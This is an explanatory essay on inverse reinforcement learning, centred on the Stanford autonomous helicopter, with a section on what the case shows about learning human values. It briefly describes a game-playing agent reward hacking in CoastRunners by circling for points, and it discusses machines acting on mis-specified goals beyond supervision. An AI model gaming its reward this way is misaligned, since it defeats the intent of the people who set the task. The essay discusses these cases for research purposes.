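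Open-loop inference selects the θ whose undisturbed flight is closest to this recording. By Cao and colleagues' formula, a gust of 0.1 lowers the estimate of the expert's first gain from 0.60 to 0.54, which implies a θ of about 0.67, so the expert appears a third less concerned about error. With many recordings and gusts in both directions, the mistakes in the gain would average out in this example, but a steady crosswind would bias every estimate the same way. In longer and nonlinear flights, even random gusts can leave a bias.

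The closed-loop measure asks whether each command was the right reaction to the error at that moment. In the notation used earlier, the mismatch at each step is essentially

(recorded command − planned command) + K × (recorded state − planned state)

where K is the gain that the candidate weights produce. It is zero when the expert made exactly the correction that those weights call for. In the example, removing 0.6 from an error of 1 and half from an error of 0.5 fits θ = 1 exactly, so the gust causes no mistake.

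The closed-loop method also needs little data under ideal conditions. Each time step supplies one equation per control, so the simulated quadrotor, with nine unknown parameters and four controls, generally needed three time steps. By the same count, the helicopter's 23 independent weights would need six, or 0.6 seconds of flight at the time step used in 2006. That assumes a perfect model, a perfectly consistent pilot and enough variety in the errors, which no real recording provides.

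In simulations of a pole on a cart, a quadrotor, a two-joint arm and a rocket, the closed-loop method recovered the parameters almost exactly within tens of steps. In three of the four systems, with constraints included, the open-loop method's fit to the demonstration improved while its parameters moved further from the true values. Cao and colleagues then ran each learned controller 100 times at each of several noise levels, from new starting points. Measured by squared distance, the closed-loop controllers' paths were at least ten times closer to the expert's than the open-loop controllers' paths were, although the results began to overlap as the noise increased. This was a favourable test because the simulated expert was exactly the type of controller that the method assumes.

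### Two gates in a five-metre room

In the hardware test, a tethered quadrotor had to fly through two gates and stop near a target. The cost penalised distance from the centre of each gate around a set time, with weights θ₁ and θ₂ for the two gates. From the same demonstration, open-loop inference gave weights of 0.74 and 0.26, and closed-loop inference gave 0.45 and 0.55. Cao and colleagues flew both sets of weights in the original layout and in five altered ones, five times each. The table gives average distances in metres.

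| Layout | Nearest approach to gate 2's centre, closed-loop | Nearest approach, open-loop | Final distance to target, closed-loop | Final distance, open-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the demonstration | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Longer planning horizon | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Start moved 0.5 m | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Start moved 0.5 m the other way | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
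| New target | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Gate 2 moved 0.5 m | 0.63 | 1.14 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Gate 2 was 1.5 metres wide, so its posts stood 0.75 metres from the centre. The closed-loop averages were all below that distance and the open-loop averages were all above it. Cao and colleagues report that the quadrotor flew through both gates in all five altered layouts with the closed-loop weights, but missed the second gate with the open-loop weights. When they moved gate 2 by 0.7 metres instead of 0.5, the quadrotor missed it even with the closed-loop weights and also failed to get near the target. They conclude that the learned cost works only in layouts close to the one in the demonstration.

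This is good evidence that closed-loop inference beats open-loop inference on a real aircraft. It is weaker evidence about hand tuning, because the experiment had no hand-tuned baseline and the tuning problem was easy. The two weights had to add up to 1, so the algorithm had only one number to set. An engineer who started with equal weights would already have been much closer to the closed-loop answer than open-loop inference got.

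The engineers had also fixed the weight on effort and the period over which each gate pulled. The pull of gate 1 fell to half strength about eight time steps from its peak, and that of gate 2 in fewer than three. These choices also affect the trade-off between the gates, and the algorithm did not adjust them. Speed was limited to 1 metre a second and acceleration to 0.5 metres a second squared along each axis, while the Stanford helicopter flew its funnels more than five times as fast.

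Inferring a full set of weights for a drone runs into the ambiguity described earlier. Town, Morrison and Kamalapurkar (2023), in *Pilot Performance modeling via observer-based inverse reinforcement learning*, want to model the preferences and skill of quadcopter pilots, so that an assistant could suggest flight paths for each one. Their cost has 12 state variables and four commands, which gives 78 unknown entries in Q and 10 in R. Near hover, the equations for sideways motion separate from those for forward motion. If the cost separates too, multiplying all the sideways weights by ten leaves the best controller unchanged, because each half of the problem can be solved on its own. So you can't tell from a recording how much a metre of sideways error matters to the pilot compared with a metre of forward error.

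Town and colleagues therefore look for any cost that produces the pilot's gains. Their experiments used an LQR controller in place of the pilot, which guarantees that such a cost exists, but there is no such guarantee with a human pilot.

### Searching for weights without a pilot

An engineer can also have software try different weights on the machine, without any demonstrations. Each trial has to be scored by a measure separate from the cost, such as the average distance from the path. In the small delayed system, a search that scored the total squared error on the real machine would arrive at a penalty near 30 on changes in command, with no information about the delay and no pilot demonstrations. That penalty would only compensate for a fault in the model, so it wouldn't describe anyone's preferences.

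Every trial on a real machine takes time, so researchers often use Bayesian optimisation to limit the number of trials. This method fits a statistical model to the scores so far, uses it to predict the score of untried weights and how uncertain each prediction is, and picks the next trial where the result should be most useful. In *Automatic LQR Tuning Based on Gaussian Process Global Optimization*, Marco, Hennig and colleagues (2016) used it to tune the LQR weights for a seven-jointed robot arm balancing a pole, scoring each controller by running it on the arm. The method improved on the starting controller in one problem with two tuning parameters and showed promise in another with four. The helicopter had 23 independent weights, and the number of trials needed tends to rise steeply with the number of parameters.

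Random trials would be dangerous on an aircraft. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2016) started from a controller known to be safe and tested new settings only if a statistical model predicted, with high probability, that performance would stay above a minimum level. They tuned a quadrotor's gains, not its cost weights, but an engineer could apply the same rule to weights. The rule formalizes what the Stanford engineers did when they started from weights that worked and changed a few at a time.

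### What fast drones use

The best-known results in aggressive drone flight rely on cost functions that engineers wrote. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a quadrotor that won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. A neural network learned to fly it in simulation, and the team used data from real flights to correct the simulator. The reward function rewarded progress towards the next gate, keeping that gate in the camera's view and avoiding crashes. It also penalised large changes between consecutive commands, as the helicopter's cost function had done in 2006.

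In *Deep Drone Acrobatics* (2020), Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues used demonstrations differently. They trained a quadrotor's neural network to fly loops and rolls by copying another controller in simulation. That controller had exact information that the real drone would lack. Nobody needed to infer a cost, because engineers had already given the controller one.

These results show that beating expert pilots did not require inferring what those pilots valued. Racing has an obvious score, the time round the course, and the engineers could add the remaining terms by watching what went wrong. The results are from 2020 and 2023, and drone racing changes quickly, so they don't establish what the fastest teams fly in 2026.

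### When each approach has the advantage

Inferring weights from demonstrations is most useful when people can show what they want more easily than they can score it, as with placing a plate gently or driving in a particular style. The machine also needs several feasible ways to do the task, because the weights are inferred from the expert's choice among them. The expert should also work with the same machine and limits as the controller, unlike the pilot in the autorotation landings.

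Search works well when the score is easy to measure, trials are easy to run or safe, and there are only a few weights. It is especially useful when the model has an unknown flaw, because the search scores real performance.

Hand tuning is hard to beat when a wide range of weights works, as with the helicopter's learned trajectories, or when an engineer can recognise a fault and knows which weight affects it, as with its first flip controller.

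## What does the helicopter show about learning human values?

Writers who cite the helicopter disagree about what it demonstrated. Some credit the pilot's demonstrations in general, which matches the group's papers. Others write that IRL learned the pilot's preferences, which goes well beyond those papers. Whether the case is also evidence for value learning depends on how much the engineers learned from the pilot's flying and how much they had already decided themselves.

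### How later writers describe the helicopter

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the helicopter an early, well-known application that brought significant attention to IRL. They write that IRL learned an expert operator's "sophisticated preferences over 24 features" from recorded behaviour, and that reinforcement learning then used these preferences as a reward function to teach a real helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

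Arora and Doshi's mistake is surprising because their account includes the number 24. In the 2006 paper, Abbeel and colleagues mention that number only in their paragraph on trade-offs in the reward, where they also explain that they chose the weights by hand. Someone who had read only the abstract and conclusion could easily have made the same mistake, but wouldn't have known the number. The remark at the end of that paragraph that the algorithm "still converged" may have misled Arora and Doshi, or they may have relied on someone else's summary. They themselves define IRL as finding the reward function that best explains the observed behaviour, and the helicopter group reported no such fit.

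Skalse and Abate (2024) make a milder version of the claim in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They cite the Stanford group's 2010 paper as an example of using IRL to learn a good reward function automatically from demonstrations. But that paper's method infers a target trajectory, and the group distinguished it from IRL.

*The Ultimate Pilot Program*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM on a paper by Coates, Abbeel and Ng, also describes the work as IRL. The commentators write that a reward function for aerobatics specifies which trajectories are desirable and how to penalise deviations, and that both are implicit in the pilot's behaviour and its variability. They are right about the trajectories, but the engineers chose the penalties by hand.

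The group's presentation of the work may have encouraged these readings. The slides Kathy Ge presented on Abbeel and Ng's work for a University of Toronto course are written from the group's point of view. Near the end, a diagram shows the teacher's flight, a step marked "Learn R" (R is the reward function) and the resulting controller, but no step for hand tuning. Videos of the chaos, flip and funnel maneuvers follow.

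Other descriptions credit the demonstrations without crediting IRL with the weights. Abbeel and colleagues accurately write in the abstract of their 2010 paper that their algorithms use expert demonstrations to learn good controllers efficiently. In *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer in The Gradient, Jordan Alexander is also right that apprenticeship learning suits fragile tasks like helicopter flight because it needs very little exploration, whereas a program that started by exploring at random would almost certainly crash. But Alexander attributes the steps of the 2005 procedure for learning a dynamics model to the 2004 paper on IRL. The mistake is easy to make because the group calls both methods apprenticeship learning.

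None of these writers argues outright that the helicopter proves machines can learn human values. Alexander comes closest to connecting the two, but treats flying helicopters as a problem of the early 2000s and says humans still have a distinct advantage at "reasoning about people's values". The helicopter and value learning are linked mostly by shared vocabulary and shared people. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Stuart Russell, defines value alignment as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but the robot doesn't know at first what that reward is. A reader who knows that Abbeel led the helicopter work and has read that IRL taught the helicopter its reward can easily conclude that a small version of value learning already worked in 2006.

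### Reasons to count it as evidence

The commentators in Communications of the ACM point out that even the experimenters did not know the reward function, the formal description of good flying, so they could not simply program a reward signal for ordinary reinforcement learning. Amin and Singh make a similar point about autonomous vehicles, where even a cooperative operator might have great difficulty describing her incentives. When people can act on what they want but can't state it, their behaviour is the obvious place to look for it. For example, the engineers repeatedly failed to write a target for the tic-toc manoeuvre by hand, and the pilot's demonstrations supplied one.

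Inferring what the pilot was attempting also worked better than copying what the pilot did. The commentators compare the helicopter with an earlier project in which Sammut and colleagues (1992) trained a program to fly a small plane by imitating an expert's control actions. The program failed badly whenever a disturbance pushed the plane into a state that was not in the training data, because it had no information about how the plane worked or what the pilot was trying to do. The helicopter's controller had a dynamics model and a target, so it could compute corrections that nobody had demonstrated.

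The helicopter also learned to fly better than its teacher. A value-learning system would likewise need to do better than the people it learns from, since people often fail to act on their values and a machine that copied them would copy those failures. Armstrong and Mindermann list outperforming the demonstrator among the usual reasons for learning a reward instead of imitating, along with moving to new environments and being able to interpret the result (*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, 2017).

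A computer can fly better than a pilot without inferring anything. The 2006 funnels were steadier than a pilot's because of constant feedback, and the helicopter was following a circle that the engineers had written by hand. Work that Coates, Abbeel and Ng published in 2008 is better evidence that inference can improve on the demonstrator. Their algorithm inferred target trajectories by combining several flawed demonstrations, and according to the commentators, the result was much better than any flight the expert could demonstrate.

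The group's slides contain another example that may be closer to value learning than the helicopter. Kolter, Abbeel and Ng (2008) wanted a four-legged robot to cross rough ground. The robot's reward function traded off 25 features. The teacher had the robot walk across a fairly simple board and marked the best path for its body and the best place for each foot (about 20 labels). An IRL algorithm computed weights from these labels, and the robot used them to plan its way across new terrain. Unlike the helicopter's weights, these came from an algorithm and had to work somewhere new. However, the labels were a person's judgements about where a foot should go, and the engineers had again chosen the features.

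### Is a target trajectory a goal?

The commentators interpret the helicopter work more broadly than the 2004 algorithm suggests. In their view, an airshow pilot's goal is to fly a certain path, which the pilot never quite manages, and the algorithm infers that path from the attempts. The inferred path, which differs from every recorded flight, becomes the controller's target and is part of the cost function. This is a fair use of the word "goal", and in this sense the helicopter work succeeded in inferring a goal from behaviour.

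A trajectory is a narrow goal, though, because it lists only where the helicopter should be at each moment of one routine. If a bird flew across the path halfway through a loop, the pilot could break off the loop, climb over the bird or carry on. The choice would depend on how much the pilot cares about the bird, the aircraft and the show, and a list of positions contains no information about that. Value learning is mainly for cases like this, in which circumstances change and goals conflict. In the helicopter's controller, the engineers had set the weights that determined such trade-offs.

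The method also needs the pilot's mistakes to differ from one flight to the next. Leave out the alignment in time and the dynamics model, and suppose that at some moment each demonstration puts the helicopter at

intended position + *b* + random error

where *b* is a mistake that the pilot makes every time and the random error has a standard deviation of σ. The average of *N* demonstrations then has an expected squared error of

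*b*² + σ²/*N*

If σ is 1 metre and the pilot makes no repeated mistake, the typical error after five demonstrations is about 0.45 metres. If the pilot also drifts half a metre to the left every time, the typical error after five is about 0.67 metres, and more demonstrations cannot bring it below 0.5 metres. The algorithm would treat the drift as part of what the pilot intended.

The engineers could deal with some repeated mistakes because they knew what the manoeuvres should look like and added that knowledge by hand. With human values, repeated mistakes are normal. People procrastinate, favour whoever is in front of them and repeatedly misjudge risks in the same direction, and there is often no agreed description of the correct behaviour to add by hand.

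### What the engineers had already decided

The inference problem on the helicopter was small because people had already chosen the 24 features, most of them based on physics, and the form of the cost. The algorithm had to infer only the relative sizes of the weights.

Nobody has a similar list for human values. Alexander explains in The Gradient that writing a reward for driving by hand would take an exhaustive list of behaviours and a weight for each one, including exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. The 2004 algorithm would learn the weights from driving data, but someone would still have to write the list. If an engineer left pedestrians off it, no amount of data would give them a weight.

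Flying is also easy to judge. A flip takes a few seconds, and anyone watching can see whether the helicopter shook or fell. The team could try a controller in simulation, fly it, see what went wrong and change one number. Reward mistakes can be just as easy to see in a video game. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by going in circles. They expect such failures to become more frequent and more serious as systems exceed human performance, act too fast for constant supervision and take on tasks such as planning cities. The Stanford team had a safety pilot with a finger on a switch, but it could take years to find out that a system planning a city had been given the wrong goal, and the city would be hard to rebuild.

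Partway through its run, the algorithm inferred some weights that might have destroyed the helicopter, and the only safeguard was the engineers' refusal to fly them. This wasn't a failure of the 2004 method, which doesn't require anyone to act on its early guesses. But in the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, the robot has to act without knowing the reward, so its early guesses have consequences and it matters much more whether they are safe.

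According to TU Berlin's lecture *Inverse RL*, Russell wants AI systems to infer preferences from behaviour while remaining very uncertain about them. The helicopter lacked the safeguard that this uncertainty provides. Russell criticises the "standard model" of AI, in which people define a fixed objective and the machine maximises it, because people are bad at defining objectives. Suppose a machine thinks there is a 90% chance that an action is worth +1 to the people it works for and a 10% chance that it is worth −20. If it considers only the more likely value, it goes ahead, but the expected value over both is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so it should hold off or ask.

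The helicopter's controller was of the standard kind. It tracked one target with one set of weights and could not account for the possibility that the weights were wrong. Only the engineers were uncertain about the weights, so the flights can't show whether a machine would handle that uncertainty well.

### People who don't act on what they value

Most methods for inferring rewards assume that the expert is optimal, or nearly so. Under noisy rationality, an exponential assumption like Levine and Koltun's, the difference in value between two actions is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. If a pilot's flips drift left half the time and right half the time, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the method correctly assigns equal value to both directions.

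A method that assumes noisy rationality works badly for someone who has decided to give up smoking but accepts nine out of ten cigarettes. From those nine-to-one odds, it infers that smoking is worth about 2.2 units more to this person than not smoking, and more data would only increase its confidence. Armstrong and Mindermann note that human mistakes are systematic in this way, and that repeated suboptimal actions lead such methods to wrong conclusions.

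They ask whether a system could avoid the problem by learning the person's mistakes along with the person's goals. They describe a person as a pair, a reward function and a "planner". The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. The system sees only the behaviour, and its task is to split it into the two parts. They prove that behaviour alone never rules out any reward function, because for every reward there is some planner that would have produced exactly what the person did. Applied to the helicopter pilot, all of these explanations fit the recordings perfectly:

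- The pilot wants to fly a clean flip and is good at it.
- The pilot wants to crash, and always picks the action that is worst for that purpose.
- The pilot wants nothing, and just happens to move the sticks that way.
- The pilot gets a reward for each stick movement that he actually makes, and never thinks beyond the next one.

Watching the pilot in more situations doesn't help separate the first two explanations. Let p(R) be the behaviour that planner p produces for reward R, and define the opposite planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) in every situation, so a perfect pilot always behaves the same as one who has the opposite goal and does as badly at it as possible. Amin and Singh propose to reduce ambiguity by observing the expert in many environments, but this works only if the observer already knows that the expert is optimal. The same limit applies to newer work that assumes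 a known pattern of mistakes, such as the standard result in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026).

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. The last two explanations in the list are close to that minimum, because each takes the behaviour as given and adds a line or two. A realistic account of a person has to spell out both the goals and the biases, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it will usually be longer. The perverse version of that account is about the same length.

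Part of this argument is informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that in a specially designed language the realistic explanation could be the shortest. They assume a "reasonable" language, but nobody has settled what counts as one.

They also use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show how badly the machine could do. Regret is the difference between what the machine achieves and the best it could have achieved. If the reward could be anything, then whatever the machine does, some reward makes its regret at least half of the worst possible. Suppose the machine chooses once between two actions, each worth between −1 and +1. The worst possible regret is 2, from picking an action worth −1 when the other was worth +1. A machine with no information can limit its expected regret to 1 by flipping a coin, but it can't do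 better than that.

Inferring people's goals is still possible, since people do it to each other all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by saying that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what sort of things others want and how they tend to go wrong, which no one could deduce from behaviour alone. A machine would have to be given these assumptions or get them from a source other than observed behaviour.

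The helicopter engineers took such assumptions for granted, namely that the pilot wanted to stay on course, that he was good at it and that oscillating was bad. They could check his skill independently, since he flew difficult manoeuvres without crashing. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that IRL can perform well on many well-specified problems, and learning the helicopter's cost weights was a very well-specified one.

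Skalse and Abate explain why the helicopter's success would tell us little about values even if IRL had set the weights. People who use IRL to imitate an expert need a reward that produces good behaviour, whether or not it matches the expert's real intentions. The match matters when they use IRL to find out what someone wants. The helicopter was a case of imitation, since the team needed good flying and any weights that produced it would do.

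Nobody could have checked whether the inferred reward matched the pilot's true reward. Arora and Doshi describe one measure, the inverse learning error, which compares the expert's behaviour with the best behaviour for the inferred reward, scoring both under the expert's true reward. Researchers can calculate this for a simulated expert whose reward they wrote themselves, but no one has the true reward of a helicopter pilot, let alone of a person making moral choices.

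Skalse and Abate also ask how inaccurate a model of human behaviour can be before the inferred reward is badly wrong. They review research on several common mismatches between model and behaviour, and the table compares four of them with the helicopter.

| Standard assumption | What can go wrong | On the helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| People discount the future at a steady rate | People give extra weight to the present, so an inferred goal may reflect impatience | Flights were short, and the cost counted later moments in full |
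| People are neutral about risk | People are often sensitive to risk, which can look like a preference for something else | The engineers rejected dangerous weights themselves, so they didn't need to know how the pilot felt about risk |
| The observer knows which options the person had | A forced choice looks like a preference, and in some cases the error is catastrophic | The pilot had four controls, which the engineers knew well |
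| The observer knows how actions change the world | A limit of the machine looks like a preference | This did happen: the simulator was imperfect, and the first flip controller oscillated in the air |

The helicopter project ran into only the last of these problems directly, and a flight test was enough to expose it. Skalse and Abate think that no one can realistically remove ambiguity and misspecification entirely, "except possibly in very narrow domains", and aerobatics with a known aircraft is such a domain.

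Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues (2021) tested IRL with many models of human behaviour from psychology. A wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors got smaller as the model got better. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the model from data instead of writing it by hand, and ran into significant practical difficulties. Better models of human behaviour may help, but they would still leave the problem of choosing between a goal and its opposite.

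### Deciding which differences were mistakes

The helicopter's most useful lesson for value learning may be that the engineers needed knowledge of flying to interpret the differences between the pilot's flying and the computer's. They treated the flip controller's oscillation as a fault, kept the computer's steadier funnels, and removed the pilot's extra forward speed from the landings. The recordings showed these differences, but the engineers had to supply the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour can't provide.

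The helicopter case supports using inferred goals as suggestions that someone reviews before a machine acts on them. Review was easy here because there were only 24 weights, each attached to a physical quantity, so an engineer could quickly see that a reward for position error was wrong. Review is much harder when the reward is a neural network, as in Finn and colleagues' robot experiments, and reviewers can only watch what the robot does. The Stanford engineers also had a simulator and time to check between flights. Reviewers would have much less evidence to judge a system that acts faster than people can follow or whose results take years to appear.

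The correction to the flip was also closer to learning from judgement than from demonstration, because someone saw the shaking and judged it bad. The pilot's smooth flips confirmed the decision, but people can often recognise good behaviour that they can't produce. Alexander's explainer in The Gradient calls learning from this kind of recognition a remarkable extension of IRL, because nobody has to demonstrate the task. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) applies the idea to aerobatics. Value learning includes learning from judgements, so a fair account of the helicopter should include the engineers' comments on its flying as well as the pilot's demonstrations.

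### How to cite the case accurately

Different uses of the case need different wording:

- **For the 2006 flips, rolls and funnels:** "Abbeel and colleagues ran an IRL algorithm on a pilot's recorded flight, found that its intermediate weights were often unsafe, and chose the cost weights by hand, with the pilot's flying as a guide."
- **For the later airshows:** "Coates, Abbeel and Ng inferred a target trajectory and corrections to the dynamics model from several demonstrations, and used cost weights chosen by engineers."
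- **For value learning:** "An algorithm inferred the path that an expert pilot intended from several imperfect attempts, in a task where engineers had already specified what counted as an error and could see when something went wrong."

The group's work on the parking-lot car or the four-legged robot is a better citation for a physical machine that ran on inferred weights.
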